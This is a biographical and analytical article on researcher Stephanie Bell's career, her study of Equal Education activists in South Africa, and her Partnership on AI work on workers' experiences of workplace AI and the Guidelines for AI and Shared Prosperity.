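# Stephanie Bell: career and research on AI and work at the Partnership on AI

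## Education and career, from anthropology to AI and work

Stephanie Bell is an American researcher on AI and work and an executive at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with universities and civil society groups to write guidance on responsible AI. She trained as an ethnographer, a researcher who spends months among a group of people, watching what they do and asking them about it. She first studied South African school activists, then worked at the consulting firm McKinsey, and later studied workers whose employers had brought in AI. She joined PAI in 2020 and around the start of 2024 became its Chief Programs and Insights Officer, in charge of all its programs. The latest dated source that lists her in that post is a 2025 conference profile, *Stephanie Bell*, from JFF, a nonprofit that works on jobs and training. The economist Stephanie Kelton, who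 once published as Stephanie Bell, is a different person.

### Chicago and Bridgespan

Bell earned a BA in anthropology and gender studies from the University of Chicago in 2008. While there she won a Truman Scholarship, which goes each year to about 65 American college juniors committed to public service. An internship in South Africa with the Treatment Action Campaign, an HIV/AIDS advocacy group, seems to have set her direction. Bell, then 23, explained in the University of Chicago's *UChicago graduates win Rhodes, Marshall scholarships* that she had learned from it that clinics and drugs achieve little where people do not believe in Western medicine, so a health program needs anthropologists who understand what people do believe. Those anthropologists also have to get their point across to the economists, statisticians and political scientists who tend to dominate development teams. She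 chose Oxford partly to learn those other disciplines' methods.

At that stage, Bell planned to work on HIV/AIDS in Africa. She did not end up doing so, but her doctorate was about the problem of getting people who trust only technical knowledge to accept local knowledge.

Before going to Oxford, Bell worked in San Francisco for the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit consultancy that helps other nonprofits with strategy. She was already there when she won the Rhodes Scholarship in November 2009. A former Bridgespan colleague who interviewed her for The Fulcrum's *Q&A with Stephanie Bell on the rise of AI* also places the job before Oxford, and Bell later said she spent two years in nonprofit consulting. Her clients included the Gates Foundation and the National Parent Teacher Association, and several of her projects dealt with how communities take part in running American schools. While researching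 for that work, she found no education movement anywhere with support as broad as that of Equal Education, a South African group she had come across in its earliest days while volunteering with the Treatment Action Campaign in 2007 and 2008.

### Oxford and the doctoral research

The Rhodes class of 2010 was due at Oxford that October (Huckabee, *32 Americans Are Named Rhodes Scholars for 2010*). Bell studied for an MPhil in development studies, a two-year master's degree. Her thesis, on how access to knowledge affected activists who dealt with the South African government, won a departmental prize (Oxford Department of International Development, *Stephanie Bell Wins 2012 Papiya Ghosh MPhil Thesis Prize*). In October 2012 she began a doctorate in politics on the same subject, supervised by Jocelyn Alexander, a historian of southern Africa, and Marc Stears, a political theorist. She submitted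 her doctoral thesis, *Knowing Politics*, in 2015.

Equal Education started in 2008 by researching what was wrong with South African schools. It built a mass membership of students and parents, with a professional staff to support them, and held its first leadership elections in 2012. Its headquarters were in Khayelitsha, a township of nearly 400,000 people outside Cape Town where the median household income was about half that of the wider metropolitan area.

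Bell opens the thesis with a public meeting at a Cape Town school in 2011. Students and parents had come to raise their concerns with the provincial education authorities, but the official who came was a spokesperson. An organizer asked why the head of the education department, who had the power to change things, had stayed away. The spokesperson replied that she did not want to bother with meetings where people "don't know much about education." Yet few people outside the government were likely to know more about education than those in Equal Education. Its board included three professors of education, some of its researchers had degrees from the best universities in the country, and its ordinary members had first-hand experience of some of the worst schools.

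The question mattered more in South Africa than it might elsewhere. The official pass rate in the 2014 school-leaving exams was 76%, but Bell cites an estimate of 37% that includes dropouts. If officials may ignore anyone without a good education, and the state has failed to give most people one, then a small minority governs despite the constitution's promises.

Much political theory would have predicted the spokesperson's answer. Max Weber saw bureaucracies as ruthlessly efficient users of expertise, and Michel Foucault saw knowledge as a form of power that governments hold over the people they govern. On either view, once officials have turned a political question into a technical one, ordinary citizens can only withdraw or work around the system. Bell thinks this is too gloomy, because citizens can learn to do what technocrats do. Equal Education taught its activists, many of them still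 at school, to argue from the same statistics, laws and policy documents that officials used, and it won some of those arguments.

Bell found that officials were often less expert than they claimed. When activists arrived with the right numbers, officials tended to ask instead about the activists' race, age or class, or what they had personally lived through. One chapter takes its title from the charge that the group amounted to "white adults organising black African children with half-truths." Bell concludes that it is not enough to speak truth to power, or even to speak it in the manner of power, because "it also matters who is speaking, and to whom."

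She found something similar inside the movement, where members judged one another's claims partly by trust and background. Talk about race was often a way to challenge power imbalances that were only partly about race, or not about race at all.

Equal Education's main campaign since 2009 had been for minimum standards for school buildings, which the government eventually issued. The group then tried to help provincial governments plan how to put the standards into practice, but it struggled because knowing how to campaign for a policy is different from knowing how to carry one out. It did better at checking whether schools in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, had proper toilets. Bell concludes that citizens will usually have more opportunity to monitor officials than to help them implement policy. She also worries that whenever activists win a hearing by meeting an official's conditions,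 they may encourage officials to think that citizens ought to meet such conditions.

The evidence for all this comes from about 11 months on site, in three stretches between July 2011 and April 2014. Bell had a desk at Equal Education's office and went to its youth meetings, strategy sessions and school visits. In return she did research and writing for the group, including part of a training manual for its youth leaders. She was openly sympathetic to its cause, made friends there and discussed taking a job with it after her doctorate, all of which she discloses in the thesis. She also interviewed outsiders, including the heads of all the education districts in the Cape Town metropolitan area, but could not get interviews with current officials at the national education department or the heads of the provincial one.

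Those gaps weaken some of her claims more than others. One well-documented movement is enough to show that citizens can master technical argument. Her account of why officials dismissed them is less certain, because for the most senior officials she had to rely on public statements and her observations of their dealings with activists. A single, unusually well-connected movement is also too little evidence to judge how often the approach would work for others.

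### McKinsey

After Oxford, Bell joined McKinsey & Company and rose to engagement manager, the person who runs a client project and its team. Her exact dates there are unclear, but they fall between her 2015 thesis and her move to PAI in 2020. She led projects for governments and companies on economic development, worker retraining, and the "future of work," meaning how technology and other forces will change which jobs exist and what they involve. PAI's biographies list these topics but no clients or findings, so it is hard to say how much of her later thinking she developed at McKinsey. The Fulcrum's interviewer calls her "still an anthropologist" in those years and reports that she left because she wanted to steer AI toward serving workers better, in the United States and elsewhere.

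### What PAI is, and two terms

AI companies founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016. Bell told The Fulcrum that the companies had seen their limits in spotting and fixing ethical problems internally. They wanted to compare notes with others facing the same problems, and to involve civil society so that they would not be talking only to each other. An archived PAI board list from Bell's early period there includes people from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and the research and advocacy group PolicyLink. According to PAI's *Annual Report 2025*, charitable contributions from philanthropies and companies pay for its work. The report also lists well over a hundred partner organizations, from OpenAI to UNICEF.

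Bell's employer takes corporate money and has AI developers on its board, and she writes about how those developers' products affect workers. Readers should know this, but it is not a reason to dismiss the research.

Two phrases recur in her work there. *Shared prosperity* means that the economic gains from AI reach workers broadly, through access to good jobs and pay, and do not go only to owners and investors. *Job quality* includes pay and safety, but also how much autonomy, privacy and dignity a job allows and whether it uses the worker's skills. A technology can make jobs worse without changing how many there are. Bell gave The Fulcrum the example of apps that organize hotel housekeepers' work. Housekeepers welcomed some of the benefits, but the apps also put tasks in an order that made no sense to people who knew the job. The hospitality union Unite Here had begun working with a professor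 at Carnegie Mellon University on a better alternative.

That example has a clear parallel in the Khayelitsha research. The housekeepers know something the software's designers do not, and the practical question is how they can get anyone to act on it.

### Posts at PAI

Bell joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2020 as a research fellow on the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative, a project begun that year on steering AI toward more and better jobs. According to her staff biography from the period, she wanted to find ways to involve frontline workers (people who do the work directly and manage no one) in the design of AI. In this role, she studied workers who already used AI in their jobs.

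By May 2022 she had become a research scientist in the labor program. Partnership on AI's announcement, *Welcoming New Team Members and Roles at PAI*, describes her as leading the design of corporate targets on responsible AI and also researching job quality. In 2023 she became a senior research scientist. She held that title while PAI prepared to release the Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity, whose creation she co-led. The Journal of Democracy's *Stephanie A. Bell*, the author page for an article she published that October, also lists her as a senior research scientist.

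Katya Klinova, not Bell, headed the labor program. Her title was Head of AI, Labor and the Economy both when Bell was a fellow and in 2023. She oversaw the whole AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative, according to the OECD's conference biography, *Katya Klinova*. Bell and Klinova presented the initiative's ideas together at a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) event hosted by the economist Anton Korinek. The transcript is GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. Bell therefore shares credit for the initiative with others, but the worker study was her own research.

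Bell then moved up from the labor program to serve for a time as acting director of programs and research. Christine Custis, who had earlier run PAI's work on fairness and safety, had held the post before her. Around the start of 2024, PAI announced Bell as Chief Programs and Insights Officer, a new role on its leadership team. Her job is to "lead, manage and evolve" PAI's portfolio of programs, which covers not only labor but also AI safety, AI and the media, and how to include affected people in research and design.

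Bell is probably still Chief Programs and Insights Officer at the Partnership on AI (PAI) in late 2026. PAI's 2025 report pictures her at that year's Spring Meetings of the International Monetary Fund. PAI's *Our Team* lists her in the post, but it omits two directors who joined the board in 2025, so it can't confirm that she still held the post in 2026.

The same list includes Sonam Jindal as lead of the labor program. Jindal had been its program lead under Klinova when Bell was a fellow. The program has since turned to planning for several possible economic futures at once. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 meeting in Washington, where PAI and the Windfall Trust brought together 46 people from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organizations to work through two very different scenarios and look for steps worth taking in either.

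## The study of workers who use AI, 2021 to 2022

Bell's worker study at PAI drew on the experiences of people who used AI in their jobs every day. PAI published the results in September 2022 as Bell's *AI and Job Quality*. Bell is the only author on the report's cover, although PAI's web version lists "PAI Staff". The Ford Foundation funded the work. The initiative's steering committee commented on drafts. Its members included the economist Daron Acemoglu, staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, and the policy director of the AFL-CIO union federation.

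At the time, public discussion of AI and work focused mostly on how many jobs would disappear, or on machines taking over dull and dangerous tasks. Academics had documented harms, but usually from one technology or to one group of workers. Bell wanted to know what the people using the tools thought of them. She asked how AI was changing their tasks, coaching and evaluation, how it affected their well-being as they defined it, and how much say they had, or wanted, in its design and use.

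Bell argues that job quality needs separate attention because employers don't always have to pay more to fill a job that a tool has made worse. She says they have to only if workers know what the job will be like and have other employers to go to, and that in many places few employers compete for labor.

### How the study worked

Bell began with a diary study, in which participants record their experiences over time in text, voice or video. She wanted people to describe events soon after they happened, with less steering from an interviewer. She then used hour-long interviews to test the themes that had come up and look into unusual answers. The research took place between November 2021 and March 2022. It was all online because of the pandemic, so Bell could not watch people at work as she had during her doctoral fieldwork.

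| Workers | Kept diaries | Also gave interviews | Route to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call center agents, India | 20 | 11 | Professional recruiter |
| Data annotators, sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 28 | Their employer |
| Warehouse workers, United States | 17 | 8 | Professional recruiter |
| Total | 78 | 47 | |

Data annotators label images and video so that developers can train AI on them. Indian call center work is a stable middle-class job, often for graduates, while annotation is often a way into the technology industry for young people. American warehouse jobs require few qualifications. Bell hoped that comparing the three groups would help show whether AI changes work the same way everywhere or whether country and occupation matter more.

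The recruiter found people in India and the United States through advertisements and direct approaches rather than through their employers. The annotators all worked for one company, which was building machine learning tools for its staff and wanted their opinions of the tools. The company forwarded PAI's invitation to the personal email addresses of employees who had experience with the tools, and they took part in their own time on their own devices. The company agreed in writing that it would receive only general themes, not individual answers.

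Because the annotators were colleagues, the researchers invited all of them to interviews to avoid seeming to pick favorites. They held the interviews mostly in small groups, but interviewed anyone who had supervisory duties individually, so that nobody had to talk about a boss or a subordinate who was in the room. PAI paid every participant. The report does not name the employers or the African country.

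### What the technology did

The Indian agents' software monitored their calls for keywords, tone and volume. Pop-ups prompted them to slow down, speak more quietly or use the scripted greeting, and suggested solutions to the customer's problem. Other functions logged the details of each call and predicted how satisfied the customer would be. A chatbot handled the simplest inquiries.

In *What Workers Say About Workplace AI*, a Partnership on AI interview from May 2022, Bell explained that the annotators worked on driving footage for self-driving cars. They used to trace an object's outline by hand and then adjust it through dozens or even hundreds of frames in which the object had barely moved. The new software let them outline the object once and then predicted its outline in later frames. In still images, they marked an object's outermost corners and the software drew the rest. Another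 program approved or rejected their finished work without indicating what was wrong with it.

In the American warehouses, handheld scanners gave workers each task and timed how long it took. Some sites also had robots that brought goods to workers at fixed stations. Before the robots, a worker might have walked 10 or 20 miles a day to fetch the goods. Other software set targets and alerted managers when someone fell behind for too long.

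### The five findings

Bell's first finding is that executives' and managers' decisions shape how AI affects a job, for better or worse. Her clearest evidence comes from the call centers, where agents at different companies used similar software under different rules.

Suppose an agent raises her voice because the line is bad, and a pop-up warns her that the conversation sounds heated. She can ignore the warning if her employer treats the alerts as advice, but if agents are expected to follow them, she has to lower her voice even though the customer can't hear her. The employer separately decides how to use the software's assessment afterward. If it is used for coaching, the agent can take the bad line into account and disregard the criticism. If it goes into her performance rating, the warning may count against her without anyone knowing about the bad line.

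Agents under both sets of rules told Bell that the software was sometimes wrong. Those who could overrule it felt more in control of the service they gave. Bell thinks that managers who included the scores in ratings probably wanted rigor, but that they made the ratings more arbitrary.

This was not an experiment, and the companies may have differed in other ways. Bell's argument suggests they did, because she expects companies that give their staff autonomy to buy tools that advise them, and companies that rely on barely trained, short-term staff to buy tools that watch them. So the agents may have liked their employer in general, and not only its tools. An earlier survey that Bell cites, Doellgast and O'Brady's *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (2020), supports this. It found that workers were less stressed where managers used monitoring to develop them rather than discipline them, though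 this is also a correlation.

The second finding, which surprised Bell most, is that **many workers valued the tools**. Workers mentioned the benefits without her asking. The call center agents said automatic logging saved time and was easier on their eyes, wrists and hands. A strong majority of the annotators preferred the new software to working by hand, and some felt less tired at the end of a shift. Warehouse workers liked technology that stopped them from putting things in the wrong place, and some took more pride in their work because they made fewer mistakes.

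The same people also had complaints. When the outlining software made a mistake, annotators had to wait for it to finish, then find and fix the errors, which many found worse than doing the whole task themselves. They had expected something called "artificial intelligence" to be more accurate than they were. In the warehouses, some people missed the exercise, and others worried that the repetitive movements involved in working with the robots would injure them.

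Bell's third finding is that most of the harms were old ones. One American warehouse worker described software that tracked her from clocking in to clocking out, including trips to get water or use the bathroom, and showed her whether she was on pace. Her employer commonly fired people who fell behind, so she and some of the other workers gave up safe lifting techniques to save time. Repetitive work, close monitoring and harsh targets existed long before AI, and Bell concludes that companies and governments could have foreseen these problems.

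Later injury data fit what the warehouse workers told her. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) describes research in which Brad Greenwood and two colleagues compared robotic and traditional Amazon warehouses. The robotic ones had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less serious kind, such as sprains and repetitive strain. In online posts, workers at the robotic sites called the job less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast.

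The fourth finding is that **AI was leaving workers less room for judgment, empathy and creativity**. Optimists had predicted that machines would do the routine work and people would move on to something more human. Annotators who had thought of their work as a craft now described it as "fixing" or "cleaning" the software's output. Call center agents whose ratings depended on the software learned to show empathy in the standard forms it scored highly. Warehouse workers who had once walked around a building that might cover seven New York City blocks now spent the day at a station of about 10 feet by 10 feet, and several said they felt like robots. Workers at all three sites largely agreed that the job had become less mentally demanding, which many were glad of but many others were not.

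Bell answers the objection that this is only a stage on the way to full automation by arguing that the stage could last for decades, possibly someone's whole career. She points to the repeated delays to self-driving cars. Her argument depends on slow technical progress, so it looks weaker after the advances since 2022. But the losses workers described to her had already happened, regardless of what came next.

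Finally, Bell argues that **employers and developers should involve workers early**. One annotator had thought of setting aside the images that the software got wrong and correcting them in one batch, instead of constantly switching between those and the ones it got right. Although the company actively asked for feedback, the annotator had never suggested this to a manager or developer, because it seemed separate from the job of making the tool more effective. In India, several agents wanted a tool that nobody had offered them, one that would warn them that the next caller was angry or help them calm the caller down. Not everyone in the study wanted a say, though.

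Bell therefore recommends that employers let workers help decide which problems to buy AI for, and give the people who use it the final say on decisions it supports. She recommends that developers start from problems that workers identify, look for harmful uses before they sell a product, and abandon it if they can't prevent the harm. She doesn't expect goodwill to be enough, and she wants governments to give workers a right to know what technology their employers use and what data they collect. PAI planned to build on the study with a set of "shared prosperity targets" for companies.

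### Weak points

A study of 78 people in three occupations can show that something happens, but not how often. Bell writes that the themes appeared at every site and came from a "substantial portion" of participants, but she gives no counts. She also warns that the themes will affect workers differently elsewhere, depending on local law, management and workers' bargaining power. The recruiter matched the Indian and American groups to the demographics of their occupations, which helps a little, but 17 people can't represent an American warehouse workforce of more than 1.8 million.

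The selection of the annotators is a bigger problem. They make up just over half of the diary keepers and 60% of the interviewees, and their employer chose whom to invite. PAI's precautions addressed the fear of speaking openly, but they could not make the group typical. It clearly wasn't, because these annotators had the job of testing the software and did not face their colleagues' strict targets. Bell herself reports this arrangement as an example of good management, but it also means that the strong majority in favor of the tools comes from people who used them under unusually favorable conditions.

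Based on the report's percentages, about four of the 78 participants belonged to a union, all of them American. Bell considered recruiting through unions but decided against it, because unions were rare or absent in the relevant jobs in poorer countries and because active members might know more about workplace technology than most workers do. Her reasons were fair, but the decision left the study with little evidence on what organized workers can achieve. According to the DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada, some union contracts limit monitoring or restrict managers from using performance data to discipline workers. Under such a contract, the manager no longer decides whether to coach or rate workers.

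The fieldwork also ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2023, Bell published a shortened, updated Korean version of the report, *AI와 일자리의 질* ("AI and Job Quality"), in the Korea Labor Institute's journal. She mentions the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and notes that the jobs she studied were becoming less creative even without it, but she reports no new fieldwork.

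Studies of newer tools suggest that her distinction between advice and orders still matters. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents could use, adapt or reject the suggestions, and those with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained the most, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Alibaba's assistant, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also lets agents send, edit or ignore its suggestions. Neither case can show what happens when an employer makes the suggestions compulsory.

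Newer tools don't always save work either. *S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey in which 63.1% of call center workers had dealt with customer complaints about their employer's AI. The article's headline quotes a complaint about an extra hour of paperwork after each shift, the kind of task that the agents in Bell's study had been happy to hand over.

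Bell names two further gaps. She did no fieldwork with informal workers, who make up 60% of the world's workforce. A sidebar based on an interview with the head of India's Self Employed Women's Association describes farmers who never use AI themselves but now get take-it-or-leave-it contracts from companies that do. Bell also argues that better jobs would benefit employers, but leaves it to others to quantify the benefit.

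### What later research adds

The closest comparison is *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), for which Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 34 call center workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. These workers also tended to blame managers and business models rather than the technology. One said that managers kept changing what they monitored. But the workers praised the tools much less than Bell's participants did, and one in Greece said, "You are meant to please the system."

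Recruitment probably explains part of the difference. Dencik and colleagues found some of their British participants through union contacts, and many of those at the telecoms company BT were union members, while most of Bell's interviewees came through an employer. Both studies found that managers were central, even though their samples lean in opposite directions, which makes Bell's first finding more believable. Her second finding, that workers appreciate the tools, depends more on which workers are interviewed.

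However, managers' decisions may not fully explain why workers dislike AI monitoring. For *Let Me Check on You* (2026), 2,172 Dutch adults rated descriptions of workplaces that differed only in whether human supervisors, AI or both monitored safety. People expected work to be less satisfying and less meaningful when AI did the monitoring, and adding human supervisors did not improve their ratings. Unlike Bell's participants, they were rating imagined jobs rather than describing their own. Having a supervisor work alongside the AI also differs from giving workers the right to overrule it. Even so, some of the dislike seems to be of AI monitoring itself.

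The American Job Quality Study, a survey of more than 18,000 workers by Gallup, Jobs for the Future and other groups, is the largest body of data on worker voice. Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* reports that 58% of workers with a lot of influence over new technology were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24% of those with none. More than half of the workers surveyed had less influence than they thought they should have. These findings are consistent with Bell's view, but they don't show that consultation causes satisfaction, because good employers may consult their staff and also treat them well in other ways.

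An experiment by Milanez comes closer to testing that. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, workers, managers and works council representatives at three German manufacturers discussed a simulated system for managing staff. (Employees elect works councils, which have a legal right to be consulted.) The participants agreed on designs that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Bell hoped for this outcome, but the finding rests on the participants' own judgment of a simulation, and Milanez calls for larger trials.

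*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) cites research that found a 16% rise in "productivity surplus" at manufacturing workplaces that gave workers a voice. The figure supports the business case for worker voice, though it is not about AI.

A sharper criticism is that companies may consult workers only for show. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), on designers whose employers are adopting AI, warns of such "participation washing" where workers have no organization or collective bargaining behind them. Bell partly anticipated this in her report by asking companies to work with unions and other worker representatives and to protect people who speak up. But in the one example of participation she studied closely, the company invited feedback on its own terms, and the annotator with the batching idea still kept quiet.

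Nobody has yet shown at scale that giving workers a say changes what AI employers buy or how they use it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which calls the question "largely unstudied," is comparing company records and employer surveys in Germany to find out how works councils affect AI adoption. The project runs until September 2028.

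## The Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity

Bell's findings from workers contributed to a larger Partnership on AI (PAI) project, the *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023). The guidelines are for anyone who builds, buys, regulates or works with AI and wants to judge how a system is likely to affect jobs. They are voluntary, although PAI had originally planned a set of targets that companies would commit to and outsiders could check.

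### From targets to guidelines

PAI announced the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative in June 2020 and convened its steering committee that September. The committee had 23 members that autumn, according to PAI's *How Many Jobs Will AI Destroy?*, an essay on the talks they heard. Members included economists, AI company staff, labor advocates and human rights specialists. Two guests from the workers' group United for Respect, Strea Sanchez and Mario Crippen, described warehouse technology from experience, including a wristband that buzzes when someone puts an item in the wrong bin. Such tools can make people more productive, but employers can also use them to watch and punish workers.

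The committee's nine sessions led to Partnership on AI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, an agenda for research and action published in May 2021. Bell was its lead editor and wrote several chapters. Klinova and Avital Balwit of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each wrote several more. Korinek was the project's senior academic advisor and helped draft the agenda.

Many organizations had promised that AI would benefit everyone, but PAI knew of none that had given outsiders a way to check. Any vendor could claim that its product "augmented" workers, even if it tracked their movements and discouraged them from taking breaks. PAI therefore proposed "shared prosperity targets," commitments by AI companies to create good jobs and not destroy them. It modeled the targets on corporate pledges to reach net-zero carbon emissions, which are possible because there are accepted ways of counting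 emissions. Acemoglu had drawn the comparison between carbon and AI in a 2019 talk.

Effects on jobs are harder to measure. A company could start by checking whether labor's share, the part of its value added that it pays out in wages, fell after it introduced an AI system. It would have to check this separately for different groups of staff, because executives' pay could hide losses among lower-paid workers. It would also have to include its suppliers, because otherwise it could improve its figures by outsourcing its worst-paid work. A developer's largest effects might be in its customers' workplaces. Competitors might also lay people off, while shoppers might spend the money they saved on other things and create jobs elsewhere. *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* left open how much of this a company should be responsible for.

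*AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), by Klinova and Korinek, set out an economic framework for comparing the demand for labor that an AI system creates with the demand it displaces. But when Bell and Klinova presented the agenda at GovAI, both said that getting the measurements right would be their biggest challenge. Klinova said corporate carbon targets had taken two decades to gain momentum, and she didn't think there would be that much time with AI. Bell wanted rigorous measures that a company without its own economists could still use.

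PAI was still planning targets when it published Bell's worker study in September 2022, but nine months later it released guidelines instead. According to Partnership on AI's *Step 1*, the steering committee was working on the Guidelines from October 2022, so the change probably came around then.

The Guidelines most likely don't set a target because a system's effects on workers are hard to measure. PAI calls the practices it recommends "preliminary" and assumes that most people assessing a system won't know how likely each effect is, and a target would need firmer numbers. Klinova wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in July 2023 that robust methods for telling labor-complementing AI from labor-saving AI were still "hard to come by." Companies on the committee may also have preferred something less strict than a target, but that is a guess.

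Partnership on AI's *Acknowledgments* credits Klinova, Bell and Sonam Jindal with developing the Guidelines under the committee's guidance, but PAI doesn't specify who wrote which part. The document's feedback links open an email to Bell.

### The economics behind them

Automation removes some tasks and creates others. In his talk to the committee, Acemoglu said that the two effects roughly balanced from the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, but that technology has since created fewer and fewer tasks to replace those it removes. He worried that AI would continue the trend, especially through what he calls "so-so" technologies, which displace workers with little gain in productivity. With self-checkout, for example, the store needs fewer cashiers, but the shopper does the scanning and may not pay any less.

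A technology that displaces workers can still be good for workers overall if it is productive enough. Prices may fall so far that customers buy enough extra to keep everyone employed, or customers may spend their savings on other things and create jobs elsewhere. A so-so technology displaces just as many people but saves too little for either to happen. Companies may install it anyway. One reason, Bell told GovAI, is that American tax law lets them write off equipment quickly but charges payroll tax on workers.

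Korinek contributed a distinction between redistributing AI's gains and steering the technology itself. Governments can redistribute gains after the fact, through taxes and benefits. Steering, which he also calls "pre-distribution," means choosing to develop the kinds of AI that raise demand for labor. PAI chose steering, and under the Guidelines an AI system advances a group's prosperity if it raises demand for that group's labor, because most people in the world live by selling their labor. PAI left universal basic income out of the document's scope, though it accepted that some form of global redistribution might matter more in the long run.

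PAI worries about relying on redistribution mainly because it rarely crosses borders. Klinova showed the GovAI audience a photograph of self-order kiosks in a South African fast-food restaurant. Once companies had paid to develop the kiosks for the United States, installing them elsewhere cost so little that even poorly paid workers couldn't compete. South African unemployment was already 29% before the pandemic, and no system existed to share the gains with workers there.

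Drawing on her research on democracy and trust, Bell argued that persuading an important subset of companies to give up a small part of their profits was more likely to succeed than establishing large-scale redistribution, even within one country. She also worried that governments calling themselves democratic were becoming less democratic.

Bell was answering Korinek's question about what would happen if machines could eventually do every job more cheaply than people. Klinova, who answered first, said that most people would still depend on wages in the meantime, and that destroying jobs too quickly could cause enough discontent to stop AI's progress. That is a reasonable case for the Guidelines as a transitional policy. They are much less useful if the transition is short, because nobody can steer AI toward complementing workers once workers are no longer needed.

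### The job impact assessment

A job impact assessment is a structured check of how an AI system is likely to change the number, pay and quality of jobs. PAI's version has 10 signals of opportunity and 18 signals of risk. The signals of opportunity include raising productivity without extra strain and meeting a need that workers identified. The signals of risk include predicting the lowest wage a person will accept and leaving new staff with fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues.

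The assessor marks each of the 28 signals as present unless the chance of it is zero, then records who would gain and who would lose, by skill, location and demographic group. The assessor repeats this for the markets upstream and downstream, to cover suppliers, clients and competitors. PAI wants companies to involve affected workers throughout, including people who might want these jobs in future, and to pay outsiders who help.

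Some signals come with conditions that limit what a company can claim. It can't claim a productivity gain that comes mainly from making people work harder. It also can't claim credit for a safety tool meant to repair the damage from an earlier AI system, such as one that set dangerous targets.

The signal about core tasks draws on Bell's worker study, in which people minded losing the main part of their job to AI more than losing side tasks. PAI therefore treats the loss of more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final product, as a reason for concern.

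PAI rejects the idea that benefits can cancel out harms to produce a "net benefit," because the winners and losers are usually different people. It says a company should plan a response to every risk, starting with the most severe, and give more weight to the people with the least power when interests conflict. If the company can't find an effective response, it has a strong reason to change its plans. PAI also considers any risk unjustified if a system shows no signals of opportunity.

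The low bar for marking a signal makes risks hard to overlook, but most workplace software will end up with a long list of signals. The list alone can't distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one. That depends on the written explanations, which will often come from the company that wants to sell or use the system.

### An illustration: software that settles insurance claims

The following case is invented. An insurer employs 200 claims handlers in a small city. It plans to buy software that reads accident reports, pays simple claims automatically and passes disputed ones to staff. Some of the marks would look like this:

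| Signal | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity: widely distributed benefits | Present | Customers with simple claims get their money sooner |
| Opportunity: a need that workers expressed | Not present | Managers chose the software without asking the handlers |
| Opportunity: higher productivity | Depends | See below |
| Risk: loss of core tasks | Present | Deciding simple claims is far more than 10% of the job |
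| Risk: harder work overall | Present | Handlers now spend all day on disputes |
| Risk: training data taken without consent | Present | The developer used the handlers' past decisions |
| Risk: less apprenticeship | Present | Trainees used to learn on simple claims |

If each handler can settle 25% more claims, the insurer needs only 160 people for the same number of claims. To keep all 200, it would have to cut its premiums and attract enough new customers to bring in 25% more claims. But cheaper claims handling doesn't increase the number of car accidents, so many of those customers would come from rival insurers, which might then cut jobs themselves. PAI therefore asks assessors to look beyond one company.

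Lower premiums would also leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere, which could create other jobs. If the insurer keeps the savings instead, it has to mark the productivity signal as "not present."

To address these risks, the insurer could keep everyone on a shorter week at the same weekly pay, pay more for the harder caseload, and set aside some simple claims for trainees. It could also buy different software that gathers the documents but leaves every decision to a handler.

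The assessment doesn't determine whether faster payments are worth losing 40 jobs. PAI calls that kind of trade-off a political question, though it recommends working out how much consumers gain for each job lost. It illustrates this with the opposite trade-off, American tire tariffs, which cost consumers about $0.9 million for each job they saved.

### What PAI asks of companies, unions and governments

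PAI recommends 15 practices for AI-creating organizations, which build AI systems, and 17 for AI-using organizations, which deploy them in their own workplaces. Many apply to both. PAI says companies should publicly commit to disclosing severe risks to jobs, let workers appeal automated decisions to a human, and pay the people who label their data more than the local living wage. It also says workers should have real power over a project, and companies should take them seriously if they say it needs to end.

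The Guidelines also advise developers to try to write the Guidelines into their sales contracts. They advise employers to stay neutral when workers try to unionize, share productivity gains with workers, and pay them for the extra work that AI creates. The annotators in Bell's study were familiar with the problem of unpaid extra work.

These demands are substantial, and many companies would resist some of them. But the commitment to disclose is weaker than it appears, because each company decides which risks are severe enough to disclose. PAI asks only that the company explain its threshold and say whom it consulted.

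Unions can use the assessment to audit a system, train members, or find clauses to propose in contract negotiations. Governments can build it into regulation and technical standards, or carry it out themselves, for example before offering an industry tax breaks to move into a region. The document is voluntary, but parts of it can become binding if they are written into a union contract or a law.

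### Use since 2023

Partnership on AI's *Endorsements* has favorable statements from 12 individuals and United for Respect. The statements are not independent, because all 12 individuals served on the steering committee and United for Respect had its own people on it. Lama Nachman of Intel looked forward to helping test the Guidelines, and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI looked forward to helping refine them and put them into operation. These intentions don't show that either company ever ran an assessment on a product.

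The clearest follow-up is a two-year project on giving employees a say when their companies adopt AI. PAI ran it with Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose (CECP), which works with companies on their social impact, and Provoc, which had developed its own framework for listening to employees. The Ford Foundation supported the project, as it had the original initiative. Senior corporate responsibility and sustainability leaders attended learning sessions, gave feedback and worked on changes at their companies, according to PAI's *AI is Reshaping our Jobs* (December 2025). CECP also released a diagnostic tool, based partly on the Guidelines, that companies can use to assess how well they listen to employees about AI.

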